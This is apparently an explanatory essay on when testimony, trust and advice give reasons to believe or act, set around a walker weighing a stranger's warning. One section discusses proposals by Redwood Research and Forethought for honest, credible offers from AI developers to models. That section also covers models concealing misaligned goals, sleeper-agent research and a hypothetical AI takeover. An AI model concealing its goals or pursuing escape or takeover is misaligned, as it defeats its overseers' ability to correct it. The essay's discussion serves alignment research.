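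Checks deter only the lies they can expose. In an experiment reported in *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2020), experts made announcements to investors, who could later detect some lies but not others. Letting experts build a reputation reduced detectable lies but had no effect on deniable ones, so fraud continued in a better-hidden form. An innkeeper who is afraid of being caught might stop saying that the bridge is down and say instead that he wouldn't trust it himself. The walker should give that remark less weight, and she can ask him directly whether the bridge is standing.

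### More than one speaker

Suppose two people tell the walker that the bridge is down. If each is right or wrong independently of the other, she can multiply their likelihood ratios. The alarmist's warning has a ratio of 2, which is too weak to turn her back. Warnings from two independent alarmists have a combined ratio of 4, which is enough that she should take the road.

If the second alarmist is only repeating what the first one told him, he adds nothing. He would have said the same thing whatever the state of the bridge, given that the first man had said it. In an intermediate case, there is some chance s that he is repeating and otherwise he has judged for himself. His ratio is then

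(s + 0.8(1 − s)) / (s + 0.4(1 − s))

At s = 0.5 this is about 1.29, which brings the pair to 2.57, just enough to change her route. If s is above about 0.74, their combined testimony is too weak to do so. It is therefore worth asking the second man how he knows, even though she cannot check his answer.

A shared motive weakens the evidence from agreement just as a shared source does. If ten people all work at the inn and would say the bridge is down whether or not it is, their agreement is no better evidence than one person's word. Agreement between people with opposed motives is much better evidence. If a woman who sells tea beside the bridge also says it is down, she is sending away a customer, so the walker should probably believe her even without consulting the innkeeper.

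In theory, extra speakers can remove the limit that a biased speaker like the hut warden faces. According to Vespa and Wilson, in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, when there are more speakers and the question has more dimensions, there is generally a robust equilibrium in which the hearer learns everything. For example, one budget adviser might want to spend too much on roads and another too much on schools. Each may have no motive to mislead the hearer about some aspect of the decision, so she can rely on each for that part. When Vespa and Wilson tested this in the laboratory, some settings produced full revelation, but hearers usually learned only part of the truth. Speakers exaggerated, roughly as one version of the theory predicts, and hearers used various rules of thumb to interpret them.

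Adding speakers can also make testimony less informative. Feddersen and Gradwohl's *Decentralized Advice* compares one speaker who has all the information with several who each hold a distinct but interdependent piece of it. In the model, several speakers tell a single hearer nothing, although the same speakers can be fully informative when they address several hearers. More speakers help the walker when they learned about the bridge independently, whereas the speakers in this model are interested parties who each hold part of one body of knowledge.

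### Honest advisers who look biased or ignorant

When hearers judge speakers by their record, even honest speakers have a reason to worry about their reputations. Morris imagines a social scientist who wants exactly what a policy maker wants and has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to tackle racism. Because a racist adviser would also recommend against it, giving her honest opinion will make the policy maker think she is more likely to be racist and discount her advice on other questions. She may therefore recommend affirmative action purely so that the policy maker will listen to her later advice.

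In Morris's model, an adviser reports to a hearer on two occasions. Each time, the state of the world is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and she observes an imperfect signal of it. A good adviser shares the hearer's aims, while a bad one wants him to believe the state is 1. On the last occasion, neither has a reputation to protect, so a good adviser reports her signal truthfully and a bad one says 1. If the signal is right 90 per cent of the time, a report of 1 raises the hearer's probability of that state from 50 to 77 per cent when he is 80 per cent sure that the adviser is good, but only to 63 per cent when he is 50 per cent sure. A good adviser therefore has a reason to protect her reputation on the first occasion. In any equilibrium where her first report is informative, saying 1 lowers her reputation even if 1 turns out to be correct, because bad advisers say it more often. If she cares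 enough about the future, the only equilibrium is one in which her first report carries no information.

By this reasoning, an honest ranger might hesitate to say that the bridge is down, because the innkeeper's friends say the same thing. But watching advisers' records also restrains bad advisers and helps to identify them, and any of these effects can outweigh the others, so Morris does not conclude that hearers should ignore reputations.

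Changing one's mind can be just as awkward. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) models advice on a question whose answer stays the same while evidence builds up. A pot is either blue, with three blue balls and two red, or red, with three red balls and two blue. In each round an adviser draws three balls, putting each back before drawing the next, and recommends a colour to a guesser. The adviser may be honest, or may simply want the guesser to choose blue or to choose red.

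An adviser who keeps saying "blue" may have good evidence or a bias, but one who switches to "red" is probably honest, since a biased adviser has no reason to switch. Her evidence for red must be weak, though. If her draws favoured blue before the round, they can favour red by at most three balls after it, so the odds on a red pot are at most about 3.4 to 1. A guesser whose own draws favour blue by more than three balls should therefore ignore the new advice. A guesser with no evidence of her own should always follow the adviser, because even a possibly biased recommendation is better than none.

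Kamijo and colleagues tested this with 262 people in Japan. Guessers who had no evidence of their own, and whose human adviser might be biased, followed the advice only about 75 per cent of the time. They were less likely to follow it just after a switch or after a long run of the same colour. When they knew the adviser was unbiased, long runs no longer made them less likely to follow the advice, but switches still did. Guessers who saw more switches came to think the adviser was more likely to be unbiased, so switches apparently made them doubt her knowledge, not her motives.

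The guessers' doubts about switches may have been more reasonable than the theory implies. Nearly 90 per cent of the honest human advisers' recommendations matched the majority of the three balls they had just drawn, as if they had forgotten the earlier rounds. If an adviser considers only the latest draw, a single "red" after five "blues" is one weak signal against five, so the guesser should stay with blue.

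Guessers followed computer advisers more often than human ones, by about 6 percentage points overall and 15 when the adviser was in fact biased. The researchers suggest that people do not suspect a machine of hidden motives. But they had also told guessers exactly how the program chose its recommendations, which nobody can do for a human adviser. Even then, guessers resisted switches by a program that might be biased.

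### When the hearer is an AI system

AI developers face an unusual difficulty in making their word credible to their own models. They test models in invented situations to see, for example, whether a model would help a criminal or try to escape human control. Suppose a developer then sincerely offers a model some computing power to use as it likes if it discloses that its goals differ from the developer's. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that the model could reasonably suspect that the offer is another test, and that it would reveal its goals but never receive the computing power. The developer also controls most of what the model sees and remembers, so the model is in a much weaker position than the walker.

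Suppose a model reasons instrumentally about its own aims. Accepting a sincere offer gains it 10, and accepting an invented one loses it 5, so it should accept if the chance that the offer is sincere is at least one third. If the developer stages 99 invented offers for every sincere one, and they all read alike, that chance is 1 per cent. The model should then refuse, however warmly the developer words the sincere offer.

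Redwood Research proposes three policies, which a company could combine:

- The company could stop inventing offers of this kind, while continuing to use other invented scenarios. The protected situations would include paying a model to reveal its goals, to show its full abilities in a test, or to help with safety research.
- It could choose an "honesty string", a particular sequence of characters, and never tell a model anything false in a context that contains it. Filters would keep outside users from typing it.
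- It could promise to compensate models for any harm they suffer by helping, especially if someone had deceived them.

The first policy reduces the number of invented offers, and the second makes sincere ones look different. Suppose the string appears in every sincere offer and in one invented offer in a thousand. Its likelihood ratio is then 1,000, and seeing it raises the model's probability that the offer is sincere from 1 to 91 per cent. If the string appears in one invented offer in ten, the probability rises only to 9 per cent and the model should still refuse. Compensation changes the payoffs instead. A model that was sure of recovering its loss of 5 could accept the offer without knowing whether it was sincere. Redwood Research admits that compensation would have to be capped, since no company could adequately repay an AI that had given up an 80 per cent chance of taking over the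 world. A promise of later payment also wouldn't persuade an AI that cares only about the next year.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns these ideas into a policy that a company could adopt. The company would enclose statements it vouches for in a pair of "honesty tags", which only designated administrators could use. It would train its models to recognise the tags and reject close imitations. It would also log every use, and a compliance officer would review the log and publish a report each quarter. The draft encourages whistleblowing and forbids retaliation. It allows false statements inside the tags in only two cases. The text from which a model first learns may contain them, because people will discuss the tags online and some of what they say will be wrong. Testers may also use false tagged statements on a model that must withstand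 every possible input, if the company has trained that model not to trust the tags.

Some versions of a model may not know about the policy, such as one that researchers have led to believe it is human. In the draft, the company promises not to make false offers of cooperation to these versions, again except when testing a model that has to withstand every possible input. The company is more cautious about compensation. It says it intends to compensate models and commits to keeping their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that it could do so later.

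A company's honesty policy is itself an unchecked assertion, and a company willing to make up an offer could also make up the policy. Cryptography does not solve this yet, because Redwood Research knows of no scheme that a language model could verify without outside tools, which the company could tamper with.

Both proposals mainly try to make a fake policy hard to produce. If a company announces its policy publicly, people will argue about it online, and later models will train on those arguments. A capable model might recognize that thousands of separate discussions are genuine, or judge that nobody would bother to forge them. Forethought's draft adds internal messages and records of how the company has used the tags, and forbids removing examples of violations. That last rule matters a great deal because a record with the lies deleted would look the same whether or not the company was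 honest, giving it a likelihood ratio of 1.

The company's past conduct can help too, but only within the limits that apply to the innkeeper's. Redwood Research criticises an experiment from research on "sleeper agents", models trained to hide harmful behaviour, because the researchers did not follow through even when the model confessed. It thinks better of an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt, who offered Anthropic's model Claude a deal if it revealed that it disagreed with its training. Greenblatt kept the main commitments, but the prompt contained false statements about how Anthropic trained its models. Keeping such promises is a good start, but it requires little sacrifice. A company that meant to break a large promise later would keep small ones now, so a model should learn most from promises the company kept when breaking them would have been profitable and hard to detect.

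Forethought also mentions a variant in which the company signs a contract to pay penalties for violations. If deceiving a model about a deal would save the company $1 million and a proven violation would cost it $49 million, a chance of exposure just over 2 per cent is enough to make honesty more profitable. The model would still need some reason to believe that the contract exists and that someone independent is checking for violations. An outside auditor would be better than a compliance officer on the company's payroll.

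Redwood Research also makes the moral argument that people should not exploit an AI's willingness to trust them. It adds that a company's employees and the public may be more likely to insist that the company keep a promise if they think breaking it would be wrong. A model that cares only about its own aims could consider this, but only as evidence of whether the company will pay.

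## Does trusting a speaker give a reason that the evidence does not?

The innkeeper's record, the walker's occasional climbs and the threat of a fine all give the speaker a motive or the hearer some information. People also rely on strangers when they have neither, and they call this trust. Some philosophers think that trust is itself a reason, even for a hearer with no evidence that the speaker is reliable. If they are right, a walker who weighs only evidence and payoffs overlooks a reason.

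### The Trust Game

Economists study reliance on strangers with an experiment called the Trust Game. An investor has £100 and can keep it or send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies whatever the investor sends by four, and the trustee then returns as much as he likes. If she sends everything and he splits the £400 evenly, each ends up with £200. But he makes the most by keeping the £400, and if she expects him to do that, she will keep her £100 and he will get nothing.

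In *The Problem of Trust*, Faulkner (2017) reports that people mostly cooperate in this game, even when they play it once and know nothing about each other. He thinks testimony has the same structure, and has also compared it to a prisoner's dilemma. The hearer is in the investor's position, except that she risks her belief instead of her money, and the speaker can use that belief to influence what she does. Faulkner borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a hunter has just made a kill and would prefer to keep it for his family, so the truth about his day would be useful to everyone except him.

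Reliance becomes a philosophical problem, in Faulkner's view, when three conditions hold together:

- Relying on the other person could turn out worse than not relying on him.
- Both people know that they will deal with each other only once, or a fixed number of times.
- The hearer knows nothing about this speaker's motives, except that people in his position generally have some reason to be unreliable.

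Meeting a fixed number of times is no better than meeting once, because no one has a motive to cooperate at the last meeting, which removes the motive at the one before it, and so on back to the first. Under these conditions it seems irrational to rely on anyone, yet people do so every day and think it sensible.

David Gauthier thinks most practical remedies "miss the point". An external solution, such as a contract or a reputation worth protecting, changes the situation so that the second or third condition no longer holds. An internal solution would show that it is rational to rely on someone even while all three conditions hold.

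The third condition is hard to interpret, because not knowing someone's motives is different from being confident that he will cheat. An investor who has to choose must give some probability to the trustee's sharing. If she cares only about the money, and thinks he will either split it evenly or keep it all, she should send the £100 when she thinks he is more likely than not to split it. If the experimenter multiplied the money by ten, any probability above one in five would be enough. Faulkner concedes that nobody is entirely ignorant of other people. But the less the investor knows, the less reason she has to choose one probability over another.

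### Gauthier's farmer

Gauthier looks for an internal solution by changing the account of rationality. His *Assure and Threaten* (1994) adapts an example from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a little later, and each would do better if they harvested together. But the farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, and he doesn't care about his neighbour, so once she has helped him, he has nothing to gain by helping her. She can see this, so she leaves him to harvest alone.

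Suppose the farmer and his neighbour would each gain 10 from being helped and lose 4 by helping, so that each gains 6 if they help each other. Gauthier supposes that the neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and the farmer a poor liar, so only a sincere assurance will persuade her. If the farmer always does whatever will have the best results from that moment on, he cannot give one, because he knows that when the time comes to help her, he will have no reason to keep his word. She therefore doesn't help him, and he gains nothing instead of 6.

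Gauthier concludes that the farmer is wrong about his reasons. The farmer should look for the best whole course of action he can choose. He cannot choose to give a sincere assurance and then break it, since giving it sincerely involves intending to keep it. His best available plan is to give his word and keep it.

In earlier work Gauthier called a person who reasons like this a constrained maximiser. Such a person cooperates on fair terms with people he expects to do the same, and pursues his own advantage with everyone else. A straightforward maximiser takes every advantage he can. Gauthier argues that being a constrained maximiser is rational because people avoid those who would exploit them, so a constrained maximiser gets more chances to cooperate.

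The strength of this argument depends on how well people can tell the two types apart. If the neighbour sees through a straightforward maximiser with probability d, he expects to gain 10(1 − d). A constrained maximiser whom she always recognises gets 6. So a trustworthy person expects to gain more only if d is greater than 0.4.

Faulkner objects that this brings in knowledge the hearer was supposed to lack. If she can recognise a constrained maximiser, she knows something about his motives, and the third condition no longer holds. Gauthier's reply is that she can tolerate some mistakes if there are enough constrained maximisers in the population. In the Trust Game with £100, more than half would be enough. But she would need evidence that her society is like that, because no general fact about rationality determines the proportion. Faulkner compares the investor to a blue jay choosing which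 butterflies to eat. On the traditional account, monarchs are brightly coloured and bad to eat, and viceroys are good to eat but have evolved to look like monarchs. The philosopher Elliott Sober showed that the proportion of deceivers at which such a system settles, if it settles at all, depends on contingent details of how it evolves.

A strict instrumentalist would also ask why the farmer should stay to help with his neighbour's harvest once she has helped with his. Gauthier considers the objection that staying would still be irrational, even though it was rational for the farmer to convince himself otherwise. The neighbour doesn't need to settle this dispute, because she only needs to know whether he will turn up. A farmer who has made himself irrational because it benefits him will turn up just as reliably as one whom Gauthier has persuaded that staying is rational.

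### The good opinion of the person who relies on you

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks everyone wants to be liked, respected and admired, as well as to have money and goods. An investor who openly relies on a trustee shows that she thinks well of him. He wants to keep her good opinion, and that of anyone watching, and he can do so only by proving reliable. So she may have a reason to rely on him even if she had no prior reason to think him trustworthy. Graham (2012), in *Testimony, Trust, and Social Norms*, quotes Pettit's description of this as "a sort of bootstraps operation", because relying on the trustee makes him more likely to prove reliable.

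An instrumentally rational walker can use this method. The alarmist gave so many false alarms that his warning was too weak to turn her back. Suppose that before he says anything about the bridge, she tells him she is relying on him and has no other way to find out. If this makes him more careful and he gives half as many false alarms, the likelihood ratio of his warning doubles to 4, and she should turn back when he warns her. Her reliance has created a new reason, but it did so by changing how he behaves.

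Faulkner agrees that people often have such a reason but denies that it solves the problem. Pettit says only that the trustee is likely to want the investor's good opinion. Even if everyone wants it, they want other things too. A trustee who splits the £400 gives up £200, so to expect a split, the investor has to think that her good opinion is worth more than £200 to him. If she knows nothing of his particular motives, she has no grounds for thinking so.

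There is also the practical difficulty that showing trust to make someone honest can fail if he discovers the motive. In *The Practical Rationality of Trust*, Faulkner (2014) takes this point from the social theorist Jon Elster. Montaigne gave a servant full charge of his purse and said that such reckless trust obliged the man to be honest. If the servant had discovered that Montaigne had given him the purse only to make him behave, the obligation would have disappeared, because Montaigne would have shown that he did not think him honest. The walker can likewise tell the alarmist that she is relying on him, but this will work less well if he realises that she said it to reduce his false alarms.

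### Acting out of trust

Faulkner's own solution depends on a distinction between trust and reliance. A driver relies on her car to start. Kant's neighbours could rely on him, as on a clock, to walk past at eight in the morning, but he did not walk for their sake. Reliance can also be unwilling, as when someone has to depend on a person she suspects. To trust someone is to rely on him willingly, without taking precautions, because one thinks well of him.

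In predictive trust, as Faulkner defines it, a person depends on someone to do something and believes he will do it. In affective trust, she expects him to do it *because* she depends on him, and thinks he ought to. She will resent it if he fails her, and may resent it even if he does it, but for some other reason. For example, someone who has waited for a friend at an agreed place will be annoyed to learn that he came by only because it was on his way home.

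One of Faulkner's examples, which comes from Richard Holton, is a shopkeeper who learns that her new employee has just been convicted of petty theft. She can decide to trust him with the till but cannot simply decide to believe that he is honest, so trusting him must require less than belief. On Faulkner's account, it requires a presumption, meaning that when she thinks about what to do, she takes for granted that the employee will see her dependence on him as a reason to be honest. If she points a camera at the till, she still relies on him but no longer trusts him. Similarly, a man in a messy divorce can wait for his wife where they agreed to meet, although she has let him down so often that he has no confidence she will come.

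Faulkner argues that people in these cases act out of trust, much as someone might act out of kindness, rather than using trust as a means to an end. Montaigne's purse shows why they could not openly use it that way. The investor likewise sends the money because she is trusting, and trusting people presume that others will do the right thing. This presumption does not rest on evidence about the trustee, so she can make it even when she knows nothing about him, provided she has no particular grounds for suspicion.

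Faulkner thinks the presumption justifies her choice because people value trust and trustworthiness for their own sake. He follows Williams, who concluded that no society can manage with a purely instrumental attitude to truthfulness. Everyone benefits from living among truthful people, but if they valued truthfulness only for its benefits, each of them would lie whenever lying served them better.

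This is an internal solution, but, as Faulkner says, an instrumentally rational agent cannot use it. He thinks the problem is built into the view that reasons come from preferences, and he solves it by admitting reasons of another kind. He does not claim that every rational person must recognise these reasons, and he does not think it is irrational to play tit-for-tat, cooperating only with people who have cooperated so far. He also does not think valuing trust is just another preference. If the investor simply enjoyed trusting people, the enjoyment would be part of her payoff, and she would be playing a different game.

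### How far testimony resembles the game

In *The Trust Game and the Testimony Game*, Hawley (2012) doubts that the two games are similar enough to support this argument, and she describes four differences. The investor has to move first, whereas a speaker has usually made an assertion before the hearer decides anything, and his volunteering it is evidence about him. An investor who never takes a risk keeps her money every time, but a hearer who never believes anyone ends up with very few beliefs. Money is worth having even if the game is played once, whereas the trustworthiness a speaker is supposed to offer, a commitment to telling the truth even when it is inconvenient, makes full sense only over a series of exchanges. Finally, people in conversation alternate between speaking and listening, while the investor keeps the same role throughout.

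Hawley also doubts that the Trust Game has much to do with trust, because the trustee never asked for the money and promised nothing. She thinks that handing over money unasked, and complaining when it does not come back with interest, is better described as loan-sharking. A speaker, by contrast, asks the hearer to believe him.

Faulkner (2012) answers in *Replies* that he meant only that the two games have the same pattern of payoffs. A volunteered assertion could have many explanations, some of which have nothing to do with informing anybody. He accepts that hearers will stay ignorant if they believe nobody, but says that ignorance is still better than believing falsehoods.

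That may be true of belief, but the walker has to act. An investor can decline to play and keep her £100. If she wrongly refuses to rely on an honest trustee, she misses a gain of £100, and if she wrongly relies on a dishonest one, she loses £100, so the two mistakes cost the same. The walker has to take one route or the other. If she ignores a true warning, she gets −20 instead of 4, a loss of 24. If she believes a false one, she gets 4 instead of 10, a loss of 6. She loses four times as much by wrongly disbelieving a warning as by wrongly believing one, so even a warning that is probably false can give her enough reason to turn back. Hawley's point about never taking risks is therefore even stronger for action than for belief.

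Another critic, Keren, objects that, unlike money, information can be shared without loss. Faulkner replies that the conflict in testimony comes from what the speaker and hearer each want the belief for, so they need not compete for the same good. This reply is correct about the innkeeper but much less plausible about the stranger on the path.

### Whether trust can create its own evidence

Graham thinks Faulkner is wrong to explain a speaker's truthfulness by the hearer's trust. Faulkner himself says that people are often truthful because they have absorbed a social norm of telling the truth to those who need it. Graham compares this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to divide $100 and neither player gets anything if the responder refuses. A responder who cared only about money would accept $1, but proposers usually offer something like $40, and responders tend to refuse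 much smaller offers. The standard explanation is that both have absorbed norms of fairness. If speakers have absorbed a norm of truthfulness in the same way, they are already disposed to tell the truth, whether or not the hearer trusts them. Graham points out that parents look after their children because the children need it, and the children don't have to trust them in any special way first.

Faulkner answers that a social norm holds only in a particular society, and that a hearer who believed people because of it would be generalising from experience that speakers of this kind tend to be reliable. He regards that as a different solution from his own, but it is what the walker needs. The norm affects how often strangers in her part of the world raise false alarms, and she can learn that without presuming anything about the man in front of her or valuing the norm herself.

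A more serious objection is that Faulkner lets hearers manufacture reasons. Hinchman (2012), in *Can Trust Itself Ground a Reason to Believe the Trusted?*, agrees that a hearer's trust can give a speaker a reason to tell the truth, but denies that the trust is itself a reason for her to believe what he says. He compares trusting a speaker to holding the cord of a clock with a loose connection, which keeps time only while the cord is at a certain angle. Holding the cord makes the clock reliable, but the evidence that it is noon is what the now-reliable clock shows, not the holding of the cord. Likewise, a trusted speaker's word is evidence if the trust has made him reliable. It may not have, because he may be a psychopath whom trust will not move, or an ordinary person who hates the hearer.

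Faulkner accepts that a hearer can give herself a reason to believe a speaker by choosing to trust him, since trust can provide a reason. Hinchman finds this absurd, but Faulkner thinks it is plausible in a society that already has practices of telling and trusting. In trusting the speaker, the hearer comes to regard what he says as probable. If the speaker turns out to be untrustworthy, she will not have gained knowledge, but she did have a reason to believe him.

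An instrumentally rational agent should side with Hinchman. Even after the alarmist's ordinary warning, the short path is slightly better for the walker than the road. If she could make herself more confident that the bridge was down just by deciding to trust him, she would take the road and, on her evidence, do worse. And if one stranger said the bridge was down and another said it was sound, she could give herself a reason to take either route by choosing whom to trust, so that reason would not help her decide.

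Trust can still affect the evidence in two ordinary ways. It can change what the speaker does, as in Pettit's argument. It can also be evidence itself, if the people the walker finds herself trusting have usually turned out to be honest. Her feeling of trust is then evidence that the next speaker is honest, as an aching knee may be evidence of rain. She can learn from the feeling in this way only because she did not choose to have it.

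Hinchman also objects that the definition of affective trust seems to cover reliance on people who are just doing their jobs. He imagines a man whom the forest service has hired to lie across a chasm so that travellers can walk over him. The man reads a magazine and pays them no attention. A traveller can expect him to take his work seriously, because lives depend on it, and can blame him if he doesn't, even though they have no personal relationship. Faulkner replies to a similar case, about a bank teller, that it is predictive trust combined with a belief about what the job requires. By that standard, much of people's reliance on rangers, doctors and railway staff is predictive, and an instrumentalist can already account for it.

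### Taking responsibility for what one says

According to assurance accounts, the special reason comes from what the speaker does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Kant's example of a man who packs his suitcase in front of other people with no intention of leaving. He gives them misleading evidence but does not ask them to believe him. If he says "I am leaving town", he asks them to believe him and takes responsibility for the truth of what he says. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Richard Moran argues that a speaker makes his utterance a reason to believe by openly assuming this responsibility.

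Rimoldi and Penelas, in *Testimony and Non-Evidential Reasons for Belief*, describe two of Moran's arguments against treating testimony as ordinary evidence. If testimony were only evidence of what the speaker believes, it would be no better than watching how he behaves, and might well be worse, since he chooses his words deliberately. The speaker and the hearer would also be at odds, because he would be offering his word as a guarantee while she treated it only as a sign of what he believes.

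Hinchman gives a related account, on which telling is an invitation to trust, and he separates telling from merely asserting. He imagines a couple, Stephen and Anna, driving home from a visit to her parents. Stephen thinks that Anna was cruel to her mother. If he tells her so, they will have a row, so he muses aloud that some of the remarks seemed a bit cruel. Anna learns what he thinks either way, but because he seemed to be talking to himself, she is not entitled to demand that he justify it, as she would have been if he had told her.

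On this view, the hearer also owes the speaker something. If a man tells someone the time and she ignores him even though she doesn't doubt his watch, he can reasonably feel slighted. He has no such complaint about a bystander who ignored the same words. Hinchman concludes that telling offers the addressee, but not overhearers, an entitlement to believe what is said. She acquires it by accepting the speaker's invitation to trust him.

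Hinchman thinks trust is still unreasonable if the speaker is in fact untrustworthy on the subject, or if there is evidence of this that the hearer ought to have. But she does not need evidence that he is trustworthy, just as a person who remembers having cereal for breakfast can believe it without first checking that her memory works, as long as it does. Hinchman thinks that requiring evidence of reliability first would permit trust only where it is unnecessary, because a hearer with such evidence can treat the speaker as a gauge.

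The walker, however, may be unable to tell whether one of these conditions is met. Suppose she might meet either of two strangers who look and sound alike, only one of whom is trustworthy. On this account, it is reasonable to trust that one and unreasonable to trust the other. That may be the right way to judge her belief afterwards, but on the path she cannot tell which man she has met. She can only estimate how likely he is to be the trustworthy one, which again means weighing evidence.

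### What the instrumentalist can make of an assurance

Rimoldi and Penelas offer a case in which they think an assurance does what evidence cannot. Roberto has a heart infection that is either A, which will kill him unless surgeons operate quickly, or B, which needs no treatment. The operation could also kill him. His test results point strongly to B, but not strongly enough for him to refuse surgery. His doctor keeps the files of seriously ill patients in a left-hand drawer and all the others in a right-hand one. From the waiting room he sees her take his file from the right-hand drawer, so he knows she thinks he has B, but he still cannot decide. Then she says, "Roberto, you have B, I give you my word", and he decides against the operation. Rimoldi and Penelas suggest that because he already had the evidence of her opinion, her word must have added something else.

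The doctor's word may have added more evidence, though. Suppose Roberto would refuse surgery only if he were 99 per cent sure of B, and seeing the file has brought him to 98 per cent. His odds are 49 to 1 and he needs 99 to 1, so her word needs a likelihood ratio of only about 2. She would have to be about twice as likely to give it if he has B as she would be if he has A and she has misjudged the tests or misplaced the file. This is easy to believe, because a doctor who gives a patient her word, knowing that he may die if she is wrong, has probably checked again. She will also have to answer for it to his family and to herself, which gives her an incentive to be right that she did not have when she was putting a file in a drawer.

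An instrumentalist can explain every assurance in terms of evidence and incentives. A speaker who accepts responsibility for a claim shows some confidence in it, which is evidence that it is true. He also usually exposes himself to blame if it is false, which gives him an incentive to be truthful. If neither is present, it is hard to see what else the hearer could rely on. For example, a confidence trickster who will leave before anyone can blame him can say "I give you my word" as solemnly as anyone, but his saying it is no evidence that his claim is true.

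The walker can test the idea of a separate entitlement by imagining a second walker who overhears the stranger's warning from behind a hedge. She is going the same way, has the same payoffs, and knows just as much about the stranger. According to Hinchman, the stranger has invited only the first walker to trust him. But the bridge is equally likely to be down for both women, so it would be very strange if one turned back and the other walked on. Rimoldi and Penelas report that Jennifer Lackey has argued more generally that the relationship between speaker and hearer has no epistemic force of its own. They reply that her arguments work only if practical considerations cannot affect whether a belief is justified. An instrumentalist can grant that point, since the same practical considerations apply to both walkers.

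Hinchman's later version of the account is more useful to such an agent. He argues that a good teller is reliable both because what he says tends to be true and because he responds to how much evidence this particular hearer needs before she can stop inquiring. If the stranger knows that finding the bridge down would leave the walker outdoors on a freezing night, he should be surer that it is sound before telling her so than he would need to be with someone out for a stroll. Someone with more at stake who overhears him talking to the stroller should give his reassurance less weight. So it can matter who a speaker is talking to. But this too is a fact about how he decides what to say, and a hearer needs some grounds for thinking he decides that way.

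The instrumentalist's reply does not explain why people are justified in resenting a lie. If the stranger invented the broken bridge, the walker will probably feel that he wronged her, not just that she misjudged a probability. She would not feel wronged by a signpost that the wind had turned. An instrumentalist can predict this resentment, and expect fear of it to keep some speakers honest, without explaining why it is justified. The same is true of an honest stranger's annoyance if the walker treats his word as a reading on a gauge. For an instrumentalist, his annoyance matters only if it affects the walker's ends, and it may not if they never meet again.

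It also leaves open why a stranger's word should be good evidence. If everyone valued truthfulness only for what it brought them, a speaker who met someone once and could not be caught would say whatever suited him. When people report private die rolls honestly at their own expense, many of them evidently value truthfulness in some other way. Faulkner therefore puts assurance before evidence in his imagined history of testimony. As with Hodgson's circle, the walker can rely on the fact that people are often truthful without explaining it. Gauthier's argument partly explains it, since a person can benefit from becoming someone who keeps his word if others are good enough at spotting those who don't. But it doesn't explain why a purely instrumental speaker would stay truthful once a stranger had believed him.

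## Can testimony tell an instrumentally rational agent what to want or whom to obey?

So far the stranger on the path has told the walker a fact, and she has worked out for herself what to do about it. But people also give advice, recommend things as worth wanting and issue orders. Instead of "the bridge is down", the stranger might have said "you should take the road", "you would enjoy the road" or "take the road".

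If she acts on any of these, she relies on him for more than a fact. When he says "you should take the road", he has also done the reasoning for her. "You would enjoy the road" is about her own payoffs, which she has supplied herself until now. "Take the road" is neither true nor false, so she cannot assign it a probability.

### Advice

On the simplest reading, "you should take the road" is testimony about means. The speaker thinks the road would best serve the listener's aims, and she can treat his opinion as evidence that it would. Advice can be more useful than a single fact, because the adviser may know many relevant facts and not have time to list them. But his conclusion also depends on what he thinks her payoffs are.

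Suppose a ranger's probability that the bridge is down is 0.02 on half of all days, 0.1 on 40 per cent of days and 0.5 on the remaining 10 per cent. The walker would adopt whichever figure she heard. Given her payoffs, the road is better only when the figure is 0.5. If the ranger knows those payoffs, the walker can infer from "you should take the road" that the probability is 0.5, and she should turn back. But suppose the ranger wrongly thinks that a wasted trip would cost the walker 80 instead of 20. The ranger will then recommend the road at 0.1 as well. On hearing the same advice, the walker can raise her probability only to 0.18, and the short path is still slightly better. She would have turned back if the ranger had told her that the probability was 0.5.

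A good adviser therefore has to know what the other person cares about. *Advising as Inviting to Trust* (2005), Hinchman's companion to his paper on telling, mentions parents who care deeply about their adult children but cannot judge accurately what is good for them. It also points out that when an adviser hardly knows someone but gives advice that presumes close familiarity with his daily life, the advice itself gives him evidence not to trust it.

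Hinchman agrees that advisers often only help people act on reasons they already have, by informing or encouraging them. But when a man sees no reason to do what his adviser thinks he should, she can do more than threaten or flatter him. Hinchman thinks she can give him a reason by inviting him to trust her, provided she speaks out of care for him. For example, he thinks an adviser can give a reason to Adam, who cares too little about himself, without first finding some deeper self-concern to appeal to. If Adam's trust in her is reasonable, the reason he gains does not depend on what he was already motivated to do.

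It is reasonable for Adam to trust advice under much the same conditions as telling, except that he also needs some evidence that the adviser is not purely self-interested. Hinchman describes an eccentric who used to sit on a park bench under a sign reading "Free Advice". Hinchman thinks that if such a man had no selfish motive and no obvious oddities, his advice might well give people a reason to follow it.

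If nothing Adam wants depends on his health, an instrumentalist has to deny that he has a reason to see a doctor. The advice "you should see a doctor" may be true given the adviser's payoffs but false given Adam's. Her kindness might lead him to start caring about himself, but he has no reason to go until it does.

Hinchman's description of how people trust advice, in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, is easier for an instrumentalist to use. On this description, someone who acts through trust may have no positive evidence that the adviser is reliable, but would stop relying on her if he found evidence that she was not. This can be a sensible habit, because the absence of warning signs is evidence of reliability. Suppose 30 per cent of advisers are bad, and four-fifths of the bad ones show warning signs, as do a tenth of the good ones. Then only about 9 per cent of the advisers who show no warning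 signs are bad.

In *Thinking Together*, Habgood-Coote (2024) holds that an adviser and advisee think together about the advisee's problem as if they shared it. They start from the advisee's beliefs and preferences, and the advisee makes the decision. Habgood-Coote therefore rejects the assumption that advice mainly involves an ignorant person deferring to a wise one. When Tariq asks Hannah how to train for a marathon, she advises him by working out a plan. If she then starts phoning him early in the morning to get him out of bed, she has stopped advising, and he can tell her to leave him alone.

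This kind of help suits an instrumentally rational agent well, but much of it is not bare testimony. If the stranger asks the walker whether anyone could pick her up from the road, and she remembers that her brother has a car, she can see for herself that the road is now a better choice. The stranger doesn't have to know more than she does, and she doesn't have to trust him.

### What is worth wanting

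"You would enjoy the road" is a prediction about the walker. Suppose the road is worth 8 to her if the prediction is true and 4 if it is false. Before anyone mentions the bridge, the short path is worth 7, so she should take the road if she is more than 75 per cent sure she would enjoy it. If she starts at 50 per cent, the remark must have a likelihood ratio of more than 3 to persuade her. An honest stranger's remark may fall short of that, because he may love the road himself and know nothing about her tastes. Still, the remark raises no new problem in principle, since she already wants to enjoy herself.

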